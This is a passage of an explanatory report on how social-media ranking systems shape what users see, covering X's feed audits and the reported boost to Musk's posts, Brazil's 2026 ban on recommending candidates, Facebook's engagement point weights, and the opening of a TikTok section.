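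Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked feed moved toward conservative positions. About 25 percent of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who kept the chronological feed. Negative views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, rose from 33 to 41 percent. These figures come from only about 1,200 people and have wide margins of error, although an index combining all the policy and news questions moved the same way. Neither party identification nor hostility between the parties changed. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views largely unaffected.

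People who switched ranking off did not move back. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to the accounts people follow. Users new to the ranked feed followed more accounts of conservative activists, which then appeared in their chronological feeds too. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to ranking contained 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed chronological. Turning ranking off does not undo the follows it encouraged. The chronological feeds that other studies use as a neutral baseline therefore already partly reflect earlier ranking. The team could not rule out another explanation, that people who had chosen the chronological feed differ in personality from those who had kept the default.

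A subset of participants let the team record the first 100 posts on both of their feeds. Conservative posts made up 17 percent of the ranked feed and 15 percent of the chronological one, while liberal posts made up 33 and 32 percent. Ranking therefore favored conservative posts relative to the chronological feed, but the ranked feed still showed almost twice as many liberal posts. The share of posts from news organizations changed much more, falling from 27 percent in the chronological feed to 11 percent in the ranked one. No published weight penalizes news organizations. They post often, which helps them in a chronological feed, and their posts may draw few replies for each person who sees them.

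Random assignment makes it very likely that the ranked feed caused the change in opinion among people who switched to it, but does not show which part of the feed was responsible. X could also have changed the system during the experiment without the researchers knowing.

### New accounts during the 2024 election

In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) used 120 automated accounts instead of human users. They ran the accounts on X from October 2 to November 19, 2024, and collected 9.79 million tweets from the For You feed. Thirty accounts followed left-leaning media and politicians, thirty followed right-leaning ones, thirty followed a balanced mix and thirty followed nobody. None of the accounts liked, clicked or replied to anything.

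X showed the accounts that followed nobody more posts from right-leaning authors than from left-leaning ones. Among the 20 authors X recommended most to these accounts, right-leaning authors received 30 percent of the exposure and left-leaning authors 13 percent. The exposure measure gives more weight to posts near the top of the feed. Among the top 100 authors, the figures were 31 and 21 percent. Accounts that followed a balanced mix of authors saw a roughly even mix, and partisan accounts mostly saw authors from their own side.

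The test accounts never reacted to a post, so their behavior cannot explain the rightward default. The supply of posts can. If right-leaning authors were posting more popular material that autumn, a system that recommends popular posts would have leaned right without ranking posts by their politics, and these accounts had no chronological feed to compare with. The difference between the left-leaning and right-leaning accounts is more informative because both drew on the same posts at the same time. It shows that the system responded to a handful of follows, as its designers intended.

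It is uncertain which version of the feed Ye and colleagues tested. X made no substantive update to its public code between July 2023 and September 2025, but may well have changed the live system in that time.

### Changing only the scoring rule

Only Li and Gao's simulation of the 2023 recommender can vary the weights without changing the model. They fed it posts about the 2024 election and classed a post as low-credibility if it linked to a site on a list of unreliable sources.

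Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33 percent of all replies, reposts and quotes on low-credibility posts, compared with 46 percent on mainstream ones. The 2023 formula lets likes and reposts make up for missing replies, so low-credibility posts score higher than they would under a rule that required some replies or quotes.

The paper's title, *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, suggests a broader claim than this. On the real platform, the average low-credibility post received about a third as many views as the average mainstream one. The formula gives low-credibility posts more reach than a stricter rule would, but it doesn't give them an advantage over mainstream news.

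Li and Gao tried 2,083 combinations of ranking weights, and about three quarters of them shifted exposure further toward low-credibility posts. The weights X published in August 2026 made no significant difference. Changing the formula worked better. When the simulation lowered the scores of posts predicted to draw few replies or quotes, the low-credibility share of exposure fell by 5 to 8 percent, depending on the threshold, and the top tenth of the ranking stayed the same.

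In the simulation, the skew comes from a scoring formula that people chose, combined with the way users react. The model only has to predict those reactions correctly for the skew to appear. The simulated model is much simpler than X's, with 18 inputs instead of several thousand, and the simulated users never adapt to what they see. Still, the simulation came close to the real difference in views between the two kinds of post, which is some reason to trust it.

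### The reported boost to Musk's posts

Staff can also decide an outcome directly. During the Super Bowl in February 2023, a tweet by Elon Musk received about 9.1 million views, while a similar one by President Biden received nearly 29 million. According to Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, which drew on interviews and internal documents, Musk's deputies told engineers they would lose their jobs unless they fixed his engagement. About 80 people worked on the problem. By the afternoon of February 13, Twitter had deployed code that multiplied the scores of Musk's tweets by 1,000 and exempted them from the usual filters and from the rule that stops one author from flooding the feed. Platformer said Twitter soon lowered the multiplier but did not remove it.

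If this is accurate, the ranking model had almost no effect on where Musk's tweets appeared. If it scored one of his tweets at 0.002 and a friend's post at 0.5, multiplying the tweet's score by 1,000 would raise it to 2 and rank it first, even though the model had scored the friend's post 250 times higher.

Musk called Platformer's report "bogus" and blamed a disgruntled employee (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a 'disgruntled employee'*). Milli and colleagues happened to be collecting tweets that month, and their data support Platformer. Musk's tweets appeared 1,387 times in their participants' ranked feeds and 151 times in the chronological ones, a gain of 1,236. The next largest gain for any account was 144. Ranked feeds include authors the user doesn't follow, so any popular author would gain something, but hardly that much more than every other popular author. A manual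 override is the most likely explanation, mainly because insiders had described one. The numbers alone would also fit a model that had greatly overestimated the public's interest in Musk.

### The jump in July 2024

The evidence for a second case comes only from outside the company. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) compared Musk's posts with those of other prominent political accounts from January 1 to October 25, 2024. Using a statistical test for sudden changes, they found a jump around July 13, the day Musk endorsed Trump. Views of Musk's posts then rose by 138 percent, compared with 57 percent for the other accounts.

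July 13 was also the day a gunman tried to kill Trump. Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* objects that the paper never mentions the attack, which could have brought many of Musk's sympathizers to X. The blog also questions the other half of the paper, which compares Democratic accounts belonging to politicians with Republican accounts belonging to commentators and Trump's eldest son. Iyer (2024) reports in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* that this comparison found extra views for the Republican accounts but no significant difference in reposts.

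At least three things could explain the jump. An engineer may have raised a multiplier. Supporters may have started liking and reposting Musk more, leading the model to predict more likes and reposts and show the posts more widely. Or more people may have gone looking for Musk's posts, without any change in ranking. The comparison with other accounts rules out only a change that affected everyone equally.

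The published percentages do not settle the question either. They imply that likes per view rose by about 20 percent for Musk and 46 percent for the others. A staff boost could explain Musk's smaller rise if it showed his posts to people who didn't care for them, but so could a news event that drew curious strangers to his account. Graham and Andrejevic write that nobody can be sure without access to the company's systems.

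The evidence from that autumn counts against a boost as crude as the one reported in 2023. In Ye and colleagues' study, Musk was among the authors whose posts left-leaning accounts saw much less than balanced accounts did. A multiplier of 1,000 would have put Musk at the top of every account's feed, though a multiplier of 1.5 might not have shown up in the results.

Even with better public data, it would be hard to separate a change made by staff from one the model learned, because each can turn into the other. A boosted post collects more likes, and if the model trains on those likes, it may keep favoring the author after staff remove the boost. To distinguish the two, a researcher would need X's record of settings changes and the model's raw predictions from before any multiplier. X has closed the data access that once made many audits possible, as *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*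 (2025) notes, and in July 2024 its public code had not changed for a year. X now publishes changes to its weights, so a researcher who saw a similar jump today could check it against the dates of those releases. The releases would still not show a multiplier that staff set outside the public code.

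## Brazil's 2026 election rule: a legal ban written into X's feed

Brazilian law forbids platforms to recommend political candidates during a campaign. In August 2026, X complied by adding a filter to its public code, so its ranking model no longer determined whether candidates' accounts were recommended. Outsiders could therefore compare the law, the code and what users actually saw, which they can't do when they only suspect that a platform is secretly boosting accounts.

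### What the rule requires

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court, the TSE, runs the country's elections and writes the detailed rules for campaigning. The ban is in a paragraph that the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024) added to the court's rules on campaign advertising. In translation, providers that use a recommendation system "must exclude from the results" the channels and profiles that campaigns have registered with the court, and anything those accounts post other than lawful paid promotion.

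The same article requires campaigns to register existing accounts along with the candidacy, and new ones within 24 hours of creating them. Accounts that private individuals run on their own initiative are exempt, and another paragraph lets individuals with large audiences campaign for a candidate as long as nobody pays them. In March 2026, the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) added a penalty for campaigns that fail to declare an existing account on time. They must wait 48 hours after registering the account before using it.

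The ban's text does not mention followers. Read literally, it would keep candidates out of even their followers' For You feeds, because a recommender builds those feeds too. But Judge Renata Gil, the TSE's international affairs director, told The Brazilian Report that the court only wants to stop the algorithm from recommending candidates to users who don't follow them.

In an order on the compliance plans that platforms had to file, the TSE (2026) also let them choose the technical means. X therefore had to turn one sentence of law into software, much as the designers of the Dutch student grant system once did, and decide which parts of its product the sentence covered.

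### One post, four outcomes

X responded with a filter named Brazil2026ElectionFilter, which it activated on August 16, the first day of the official campaign. According to The Brazilian Report, the filter stops the For You feed from showing a registered candidate's posts to users who don't follow that candidate. The posts stay on the candidate's profile, and anyone can still search for them.

Suppose a candidate for Congress posts a video about bus fares. Phoenix, X's ranking model, predicts that every viewer has a 20 percent chance of liking it and a 3 percent chance of replying, and all other predictions are zero. With the weights X published that August, the video scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.25. For viewers who don't follow the candidate, X's usual discount lowers this to 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The next step depends on whether the viewer follows the candidate and whether the candidate's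 account is on the filter's list.

| Account on X's list? | Viewer follows the candidate? | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.25 | Competes for a place in the feed |
| Yes | No | 0.1875 | Filter drops the video |
| No | Yes | 0.25 | Competes for a place in the feed |
| No | No | 0.1875 | Competes for a place in the feed |

In the second row, Phoenix has no discretion, because no prediction it makes can get the video shown. Even if it predicted with certainty that the viewer would both like the video and reply, the video would score 4.125 after the discount and the viewer still wouldn't see it. For followers, Phoenix has as much discretion as before, since it can still rank the video first or too far down for anyone to reach.

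The last row shows why the list has to be complete. Without the filter, Phoenix determines which candidates strangers see, and two similar candidates may get similar exposure. A complete list hides both from strangers, but an incomplete list may hide only one, which can treat them less equally than having no filter.

Candidates can't buy back the lost reach on X either. The law allows paid promotion, but X bans political advertising in Brazil, according to X Brasil's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), the compliance plan that X's local subsidiary filed with the court. This probably hurts newcomers most, because a candidate with 300 followers has hardly any audience left in the For You feed, unlike one with a million. Still, the stakes were smaller than they would have been on other platforms. The plan cites a survey in which about 16 percent of Brazilian internet users aged 16 and over used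 X daily, compared with 73 percent for Instagram.

### Censorship or equal treatment

*X Changes Brazil Election Algorithm, and the US Calls It Censorship* (Morales, August 17, 2026) reported that Sarah B. Rogers, the US under secretary of state for public diplomacy, had objected to the change. Gil replied that the rule is not censorship under Brazil's constitution, because the court isn't asking anyone to remove a candidate's posts. She said the court leaves voluntary choices alone, but artificial distribution has no place in a free vote. Experts defended the rule as a way to keep the contest between candidates equal, according to *TSE barra recomendação algorítmica de candidatos nas redes* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026).

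Gil is right that the filter deletes nothing, and the rule covers every candidate whatever their opinions, so "censorship" is a poor description of it. But her distinction between voluntary and artificial is less clear than she suggests, because X also ranks the posts it shows to a candidate's followers, and that ranking is no less artificial than the one the court forbids. The rule also keeps unknown candidates from reaching many voters who would only have come across them through a recommendation.

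Supporters of the rule believe that recommenders do not treat candidates equally if left alone. The Brazilian Report cites two American audits from 2024. One is Ye and colleagues' test of X with 120 automated accounts. The other used 323 automated accounts on TikTok and found that those set up as Republican received about 11.5 percent more content matching their politics than those set up as Democratic. Engagement figures could not explain the gap. Both audits give a court reason for concern, but neither measured how any platform treated Brazilian candidates.

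*Protegendo o oásis enquanto aprendemos a usá-lo*, a Brazilian critique older than Rogers's, was written before the rule first applied, in the 2024 municipal elections. It warned that the rule could lead to selective suppression of content, and recommended applying the ban only where a judge had ordered it and repealing it after the vote. Its objection has proved more accurate than Rogers's, because X's incomplete list made the suppression selective in 2026.

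### The accounts that X left out

On August 25, Abramo (2026) reported in *X limita alcance de candidatos, mas deixa Nikolas e aliados fora* that X's list did not include Nikolas Ferreira, a prominent right-wing politician, or his allies. *Após deixar 1.442 candidatos fora de filtro, X é alvo de denúncia* (Lourenço, 2026) describes how Sleeping Giants Brasil, an activist group, then compared the list in X's public code with the accounts that campaigns had declared to the court. On August 23 the filter covered 665 accounts, and the group found at least 1,442 more candidates' accounts that were missing, so the filter covered less than a third of the accounts the group had identified.

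It is unclear why they were missing. Ferreira's absence looks suspicious on its own, but X had left out more than twice as many accounts as it had included, which would also fit a badly imported or outdated register. Comparing the parties of the listed and missing candidates would help distinguish neglect from favoritism. X may also have expected the list to fill up gradually. Its compliance plan lists ten controls that would all be running by October 4, the day of the first vote, and one of them is loading candidates' final account names. But according to the plan, those names are for monitoring, so the filter may use a different list.

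By August 26, X had updated its system, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Após descumprir regra, X atualiza algoritmo para impedir que perfil de candidato* (2026). Lourenço reports that X added the missing accounts. If the same accounts had been missing since the start, their owners had a ten-day advantage in the seven-week campaign before the first vote.

Sleeping Giants had a complaint to Brazil's electoral prosecutors ready when it noticed that X was still recommending candidates in "Who to follow", the part of the site that suggests accounts. The group delayed filing for about two days to run more tests and had Verifact document the sessions in reports that preserve the browsing, screenshots and screen recordings. In the latest session, on August 27, the suggestions included Ferreira, Sergio Moro and Tarcísio de Freitas, and Ferreira came up repeatedly, according to Humberto Ribeiro,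 the group's legal director.

A few recorded sessions are enough to show that X had not fully implemented the ban, since full implementation would have prevented these suggestions. They can't show how many users got the suggestions or whether X favored Ferreira over other candidates. X can't easily argue that the law was vague, because the resolution bans recommending profiles as well as posts, and "Who to follow" only suggests profiles.

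Anyone with the court's register could find the missing names, because X had published the list, but the group discovered the suggestions only by using the site. In its compliance plan, X argues that the public code lets outsiders confirm that no explicit factor promotes or suppresses political content. The code did let them check part of what X was doing, but even a correct list in the For You code would not show whether the rest of the site followed the rule.

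### What the court did before the vote

OECD's *Brazilian Electoral Court Demands X Explain Algorithmic Bias in Candidate Recommendations*, an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the court first gave X 24 hours to explain itself and demanded that it preserve data and submit to a judicial audit. The entry contradicts itself about what X had done. It says X had excluded more than 1,500 candidates' accounts "from visibility", which would mean they had lost reach, but later describes an incomplete system for excluding candidates that might amplify some of them unfairly. The later description matches what Sleeping Giants found, so X had almost certainly left the accounts out of its filter, which meant they could reach more people.

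On August 31, Jornal de Brasília's *X aponta lacunas em regra do TSE sobre exclusão de candidatos* (2026) reported that X had told the court the rule had gaps and had asked the court to suspend it. The court apparently did not do so, because in late October President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign was still accusing his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, of evading the restrictions.

Lula's campaign also alleged that Meta and X were benefiting Bolsonaro. On October 23, two days before the runoff, the court's inspector general ordered both companies to explain how they treated the candidates (Gullino, *Corregedor do TSE manda Meta e X explicarem tratamentos a candidaturas*, 2026). They had 24 hours to answer questions about their use of AI, the posts they had removed and how they distributed political content (O Dia, *TSE dá 24 horas para Meta e X explicarem tratamento de candidaturas*, 2026).

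The next day, newspapers gave nearly opposite accounts of a further ruling. *TSE rejeita pedido de Lula para proibir plataformas de recomendar perfis* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026) reported that the court had refused to stop platforms from recommending the profiles of Ferreira and Pablo Marçal, another right-wing influencer. *TSE exige relatórios da Meta e do X sobre Nikolas e Marçal* (Grandi, 2026) reported that the court had partly granted Lula's request and restricted the recommendation of the two men's posts. Most likely both are accurate, and the court declined to ban recommendations of the profiles outright but limited recommendations of some posts.

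The request concerned posts that Bolsonaro had been publishing jointly with allies, which Lula's campaign suspected were a way around the ban, Jornal de Brasília reports. The resolution covers content posted on a registered account, but a joint post can belong to both a registered and an unregistered account, and the text does not specify which one counts. Ferreira's status had also become uncertain. His account had belonged on X's list in August, so by October the ban either no longer covered him or was not working.

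In both cases, a person has to decide whether a post counts as the candidate's before any filter can drop it. X Brasil, the company that answers to the court, states in its plan that it has no technical or legal means of intervening in how X operates, and that only the foreign companies running the platform can do so.

The court's president, Kassio Nunes Marques, had earlier cut external audits from the draft rules and replaced the platforms' monthly reports with annual ones, according to The Brazilian Report. But on October 24 the court ordered Meta and X to report on Ferreira and Marçal every six hours, Grandi writes. Brazilians voted the next day, so the court could have received only a few of these reports before the polls opened.

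## Facebook's News Feed: how staff set the value of a like, a comment and an angry face

Unlike X, Facebook keeps its ranking weights secret. Outsiders know many of the older weights because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed internal documents to US regulators and Congress in 2021. The documents include memos in which staff argue about how many points a comment or an angry face should earn, so readers can see who made these decisions and who objected. Reporters chose which passages to quote, though, and may have favored memos about problems over those about routine successes because problems make better stories.

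### How staff chose the points

People commented, liked and reshared less on Facebook during 2017, and posted less about their own lives. In November, the team behind News Feed, the app's main page, decided to rank posts by the "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) they would produce. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced the change in January 2018 and presented it as a sacrifice for users' well-being. He expected users to spend less time on Facebook, and cited research that interacting with people was better for them than passively watching videos. Internally, staff gave another reason, the fear that users would eventually leave, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021).

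The team had little more than a month to set a value for each interaction. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* takes the values for the first half of 2018 from an internal note dated December 21, 2017.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz report that an RSVP was worth 30 points, perhaps from a different version of the list. A comment counted as significant if it contained at least five different words or word-like pieces. Facebook could then multiply the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A five-word comment to a stranger therefore earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, whether it was an insult or a condolence.

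Staff based the values partly on surveys of more than 69,000 people in five countries. Respondents cared more about who interacted with them than about how, and many saw little value in having their posts reshared. A reshare still earned 5 points, or 30 if the sharer added enough text. Staff also ran experiments that gave some posts a few extra likes or comments and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write in response. The points thus reflected both what people found meaningful and what kept them posting. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, thought the research looked limited because the note doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. Facebook replied that it had done a lot of research and tested the new scale three times before launch.

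Facebook's software can use more than 10,000 signals to predict how likely a post is to produce each kind of interaction, according to Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. Facebook used the points it gave each interaction both to rank posts and to measure its own success, so a change that lowered the "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) score would also make the company's results look worse.

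### More comments, and angrier ones

The change worked at first by Facebook's own measures. In tests in August 2018, it slowed the decline in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. People spent less time on the platform in those tests, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but a research note from November 2019 lists more time on News Feed among the benefits. Results also varied by country. In April 2018, staff found that the change was reducing the number of daily users on Android phones in India, and by the end of September they were mixing more video into feeds in 11 countries.

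That fall, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were doing best. A BuzzFeed list titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people who were attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Its posts about animals and self-care struggled. Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13 percent in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher looked into it that November and found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks. After checking 13 other publishers and websites, the researcher concluded that the problem went well beyond BuzzFeed. (This is only a correlation, and a big story may attract both clicks and abuse.)

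Political parties changed what they posted. In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had gone from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80 percent negative, and that the team blamed the new ranking. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints. These are the parties' own explanations, and they had an incentive to blame Facebook rather than themselves. Still, parties in four very different countries gave similar accounts.

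Evidence from outside the company is weaker. The risk consultancy Constella Intelligence found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose 43 percent in 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan separatism in fall 2017, which could explain the rise. In the United States, Kevin Reuning and co-authors concluded that the change may have doubled how often local Republican parties' posts were shared relative to Democratic ones by early 2019, even though the Democrats posted more often. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that they found it difficult to be sure of the cause.

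Facebook's model ranked posts partly by the comments it predicted they would get, and a comment was worth 30 points. Arguments produce comments, so the model favored posts that started arguments, though nobody at Facebook had designed it to favor outrage. Publishers and political parties noticed what spread and wrote more of it, which gave the model more of these posts to choose from. Executives had set the goal and staff had set the points, but the result came from the model and the people posting, and nobody had planned it. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* concludes from Facebook's history, as Narayanan does from recommenders in general, that engineers have little control over the results. But staff saw this result within a year, and the company could have changed the points at any time.

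### The angry face, from five points to zero

In 2016, Facebook added five reactions to the like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. The next year, it gave each five times the weight of a like, reasoning that choosing an emoji took more effort and showed stronger feeling. In public, it said that reactions counted "a little more than likes". Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* fairly objects that the title of Merrill and Oremus's article suggests Facebook singled out anger, when all five reactions had the same weight.

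Users also rarely clicked the angry face. According to a 2020 document, they clicked it 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion for love and 63 billion for like. At five points each, angry reactions would have added about 2 billion points a week and love reactions 55 billion. Dropping the angry face from the formula would hardly have changed the average post's score. But angry reactions were much more frequent on low-quality political news and on misinformation about politics and health, so their weight mattered more for those posts than for the average post.

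An angry-face click was also ambiguous. Zuckerberg once told a user in a public reply that people could use the angry face to show dislike, but News Feed counted each click in the post's favor.

| Date | Weight of an angry reaction (like = 1) |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 |
| September or October 2020 | 0 |

The first three weights applied to every reaction. The date of the last cut is slightly uncertain, because Merrill and Oremus place it in September, while Metz quotes an internal post from September 15 that gave a planned date of around October 1.

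Staff spent more than a year arguing for that cut. In July 2019, they began circulating a proposal to count several reactions no more than a like, or not at all, because "angry", "wow" and "haha" were all more common on toxic posts and misinformation. The company dropped the worldwide version at the last minute. An employee later wrote that "the voice of caution won out", meaning that Facebook preferred not to distinguish between emotions. One good reason for caution, which an employee pointed out, was that posts that make people angry might be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes. Another was that reactions differ in meaning from place to place. In Myanmar, people took a "haha" on a serious post as an insult.

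In 2020, further research found that users disliked receiving angry reactions on their own posts, whether from friends or strangers. Staff considered weights of 0 and 0.5 for the angry face and chose 0 after asking the communications department which would be more "externally defendable".

After Facebook cut the value of the angry face, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. The cut may not explain all of the improvement, because Facebook made other changes at about the same time. It raised "love" and "sad" to two points and stopped counting single-character comments, such as a lone period, which had earned 15 points each. Even so, the result suggests that Facebook could make the feed calmer without reducing engagement.

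### Reshares and Zuckerberg's condition

Staff also traced much of the anger and misinformation to reshares. In April 2019, a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Others looked at "downstream MSI", a prediction of how much sharing and commenting a post would cause as people reshared it. A high prediction could raise a post in one user's feed because of what other people might later do with it.

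In spring 2020, after early tests had reduced false content, Facebook cut back downstream MSI for political and health posts. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other content. In a memo that April, she told colleagues that he was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." This was a decision about the goal, because it allowed a fix only if it did not materially reduce MSI, the measure that had caused the trouble.

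An internal announcement, Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, explains why it mattered that the fix covered only some topics. A classifier had to recognize a post as political before the fix applied, and staff knew that it missed many such posts in countries the company considered at risk of violence. They planned a month-long test in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States, with 1 percent of users as a control group and 3 percent divided among these measures:

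- a speed limit on posts moving quickly from one resharer to the next
- a demotion for reshares of reshares
- the removal of downstream sharing predictions for all content

None of the three requires software to determine what a post is about, so staff considered them easier to defend. Staff had also already found that demoting deep reshares was effective against inflammatory posts in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia.

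Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, defended the company by saying that people will exploit any optimization in some way, which is why Facebook has a team to find and limit the damage. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that a ranking change is not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions in American society were growing long before Facebook. Both points are fair, but they don't explain why the company kept weights that its own team had asked it to change.

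### Demotions that failed and measures for emergencies

If Facebook's software rated a post as bad, the company could demote it by halving its score. An average post scored a few hundred, so this usually pushed it far down the feed. In 2019, however, a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. Even when the software rated such a post correctly and the penalty worked as written, the post stayed at the top because half a billion was still the highest score.

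Staff could not always find out why a post ranked where it did. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists a memo by an employee who missed having an internal tool called "Understand This Post's Ranking", which the company no longer offered.

Facebook also tended to give high weights to features it wanted people to adopt. Live video could get a weight of up to 600, which helped several low-quality videos go viral quickly. Immediately after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, the company capped that weight at 60.

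The cap was one of Facebook's "break the glass" measures, temporary changes for emergencies. The company made 63 such changes to the feed around the 2020 election, according to Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*. Facebook wanted to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible while false claims of voter fraud were spreading. The public still doesn't know when most of the changes took effect or what each one did. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, cite an analysis of browsing data from 1.3 million Americans that found a November 2020 change reduced daily visits to low-quality publishers but had little effect on their traffic from month to month. Some employees have said the company later withdrew the emergency measures for the sake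 of growth.

### Switching ranking off during the 2020 election

In a May 2018 presentation, one employee asked whether Facebook should rank posts at all and answered "Probably", adding that even the question felt "slightly blasphemous". Wherever Facebook had disabled ranking, people immediately used the site less. But the employee also thought that ranking had made friendship on the site less meaningful. Because the feed hides posts from friends who don't interest them, users lose nothing by accepting another friend, and these extra connections help bad posts spread to more people.

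*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested how ranking affected users' politics. The team, which included Meta employees, moved a random group of consenting American users to a newest-first feed from September 24 to December 23, 2020. These users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that, on Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half. Like-minded sources supplied 48.1 percent of what users in the newest-first group saw, compared with 53.7 percent in the ranked feed. The share from sources on the other political side also fell, from 20.7 percent to 18.7 percent.

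Even so, users' polarization and political knowledge did not change significantly. Related experiments that removed reshares, or cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third, did not measurably change polarization either.

Three months may be too short to change anyone's politics. The experiment also gave only some users a chronological feed, so they still saw posts written to do well under ranking. Milli and colleagues point out that this design can't measure how ranking affects what people produce, which is the effect the Polish and Spanish parties had complained about.

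Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Facebook introduced the emergency changes during the experiment, so the ranked feed being tested was not the ordinary one. Guess and colleagues' paper did not report those changes. Using a different dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views dropped by about 24 percent between November 3, 2020, and March 8, 2021. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. The emergency changes could account for a considerable part of that gap.

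A rough calculation suggests that ordinary ranking would still have shown about 22 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. If the chronological feed's share of such content is set at 100, the ranked feed's share was 59.1, and reversing a 24 percent drop raises that to 77.8 (59.1 ÷ 0.76). The true figure could be quite different, because the two studies define untrustworthy content differently and the experiment began almost six weeks before the drop did. On these numbers, the criticism makes the finding about misinformation smaller but doesn't reverse it. It remains unknown whether people's attitudes would have changed in a comparison with ordinary ranking.

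Courthouse News reported that *Science* published the criticism with a letter from the original authors. The journal also ran an accompanying editorial, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024). The original paper had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results, but readers could not tell from this that the system had changed halfway through the study. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told Thorp that Facebook had announced changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely.

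### Less politics from 2021, more from 2025

Meta's public description of the feed resembles the older system in outline. Meta still uses thousands of signals to predict which posts will interest the user.

On February 10, 2021, Facebook announced tests of showing people less political content. That August, it began giving less weight to how likely users were to comment on or share political posts, a change similar to one Zuckerberg had declined to make more broadly the year before. Backstrom said that for sensitive topics such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. Meta had applied the policy worldwide by July 2022, and in April 2023 it stopped the feed from showing several political posts in a row. On January 7, 2025, after Donald Trump's election victory, Meta announced that it would end the policy.

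Talaga and colleagues measured the effect from outside Facebook, using 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organizations. Reactions to these posts fell by about 78 percent between 2021 and 2024, although the organizations did not post less. Reactions to 21 pages run by shops, sports leagues and other non-news organizations rose by 78 percent over the same period, which makes it unlikely that people were simply losing interest in Facebook. Reactions are only a stand-in for views, but the two sharpest drops came around the time of the worldwide expansion in 2022 and the further restrictions in 2023.

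When the policy ended, average reactions per news post rose from 633 to 1,193. Trump's return probably explains some of the rise, because it may have begun a few weeks before the announcement, and news posts had also drawn more reactions around the 2016 and 2020 elections. Low-quality outlets had lost the most under the policy, and only low- and medium-quality outlets gained after it ended. Talaga and colleagues could not tell whether the new ranking favored these outlets or whether readers were reacting to the contentious start of Trump's presidency.

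### Adding language models

Meta now intends to change the models as well as the weights. According to Bekavac and Mayer, Zuckerberg said on the earnings call for the last quarter of 2025 that the company was "working on merging LLMs with the recommendation systems" behind Facebook, Instagram, Threads and its advertising. LLMs are large language models, such as X's Grok. It is unclear from this remark whether they will label posts, predict reactions or do both, as they do at X.

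A model that labels posts could distinguish an insult from a condolence, which the 2018 formula could not, but staff would still have to decide how many points each one deserved. If a comment still earned 30 points whatever it said, a model that only predicted reactions more accurately might make the old problem worse, because it would help the feed find the posts most likely to start an argument.

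## TikTok: the leaked scoring formula and videos boosted by staff

TikTok plays one video at a time and picks the next one. A Facebook user can look over several posts and open one, but a TikTok user mostly watches or swipes away, so the recommender determines more of what people see. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, call this "indirect" agency, because users can influence the feed by liking, commenting and sharing but can't choose the next video. Unlike X, TikTok has not published its ranking code, so outsiders have pieced together how the system works from a leaked document, company papers, court filings and tests with automated accounts.

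### Predictions and values

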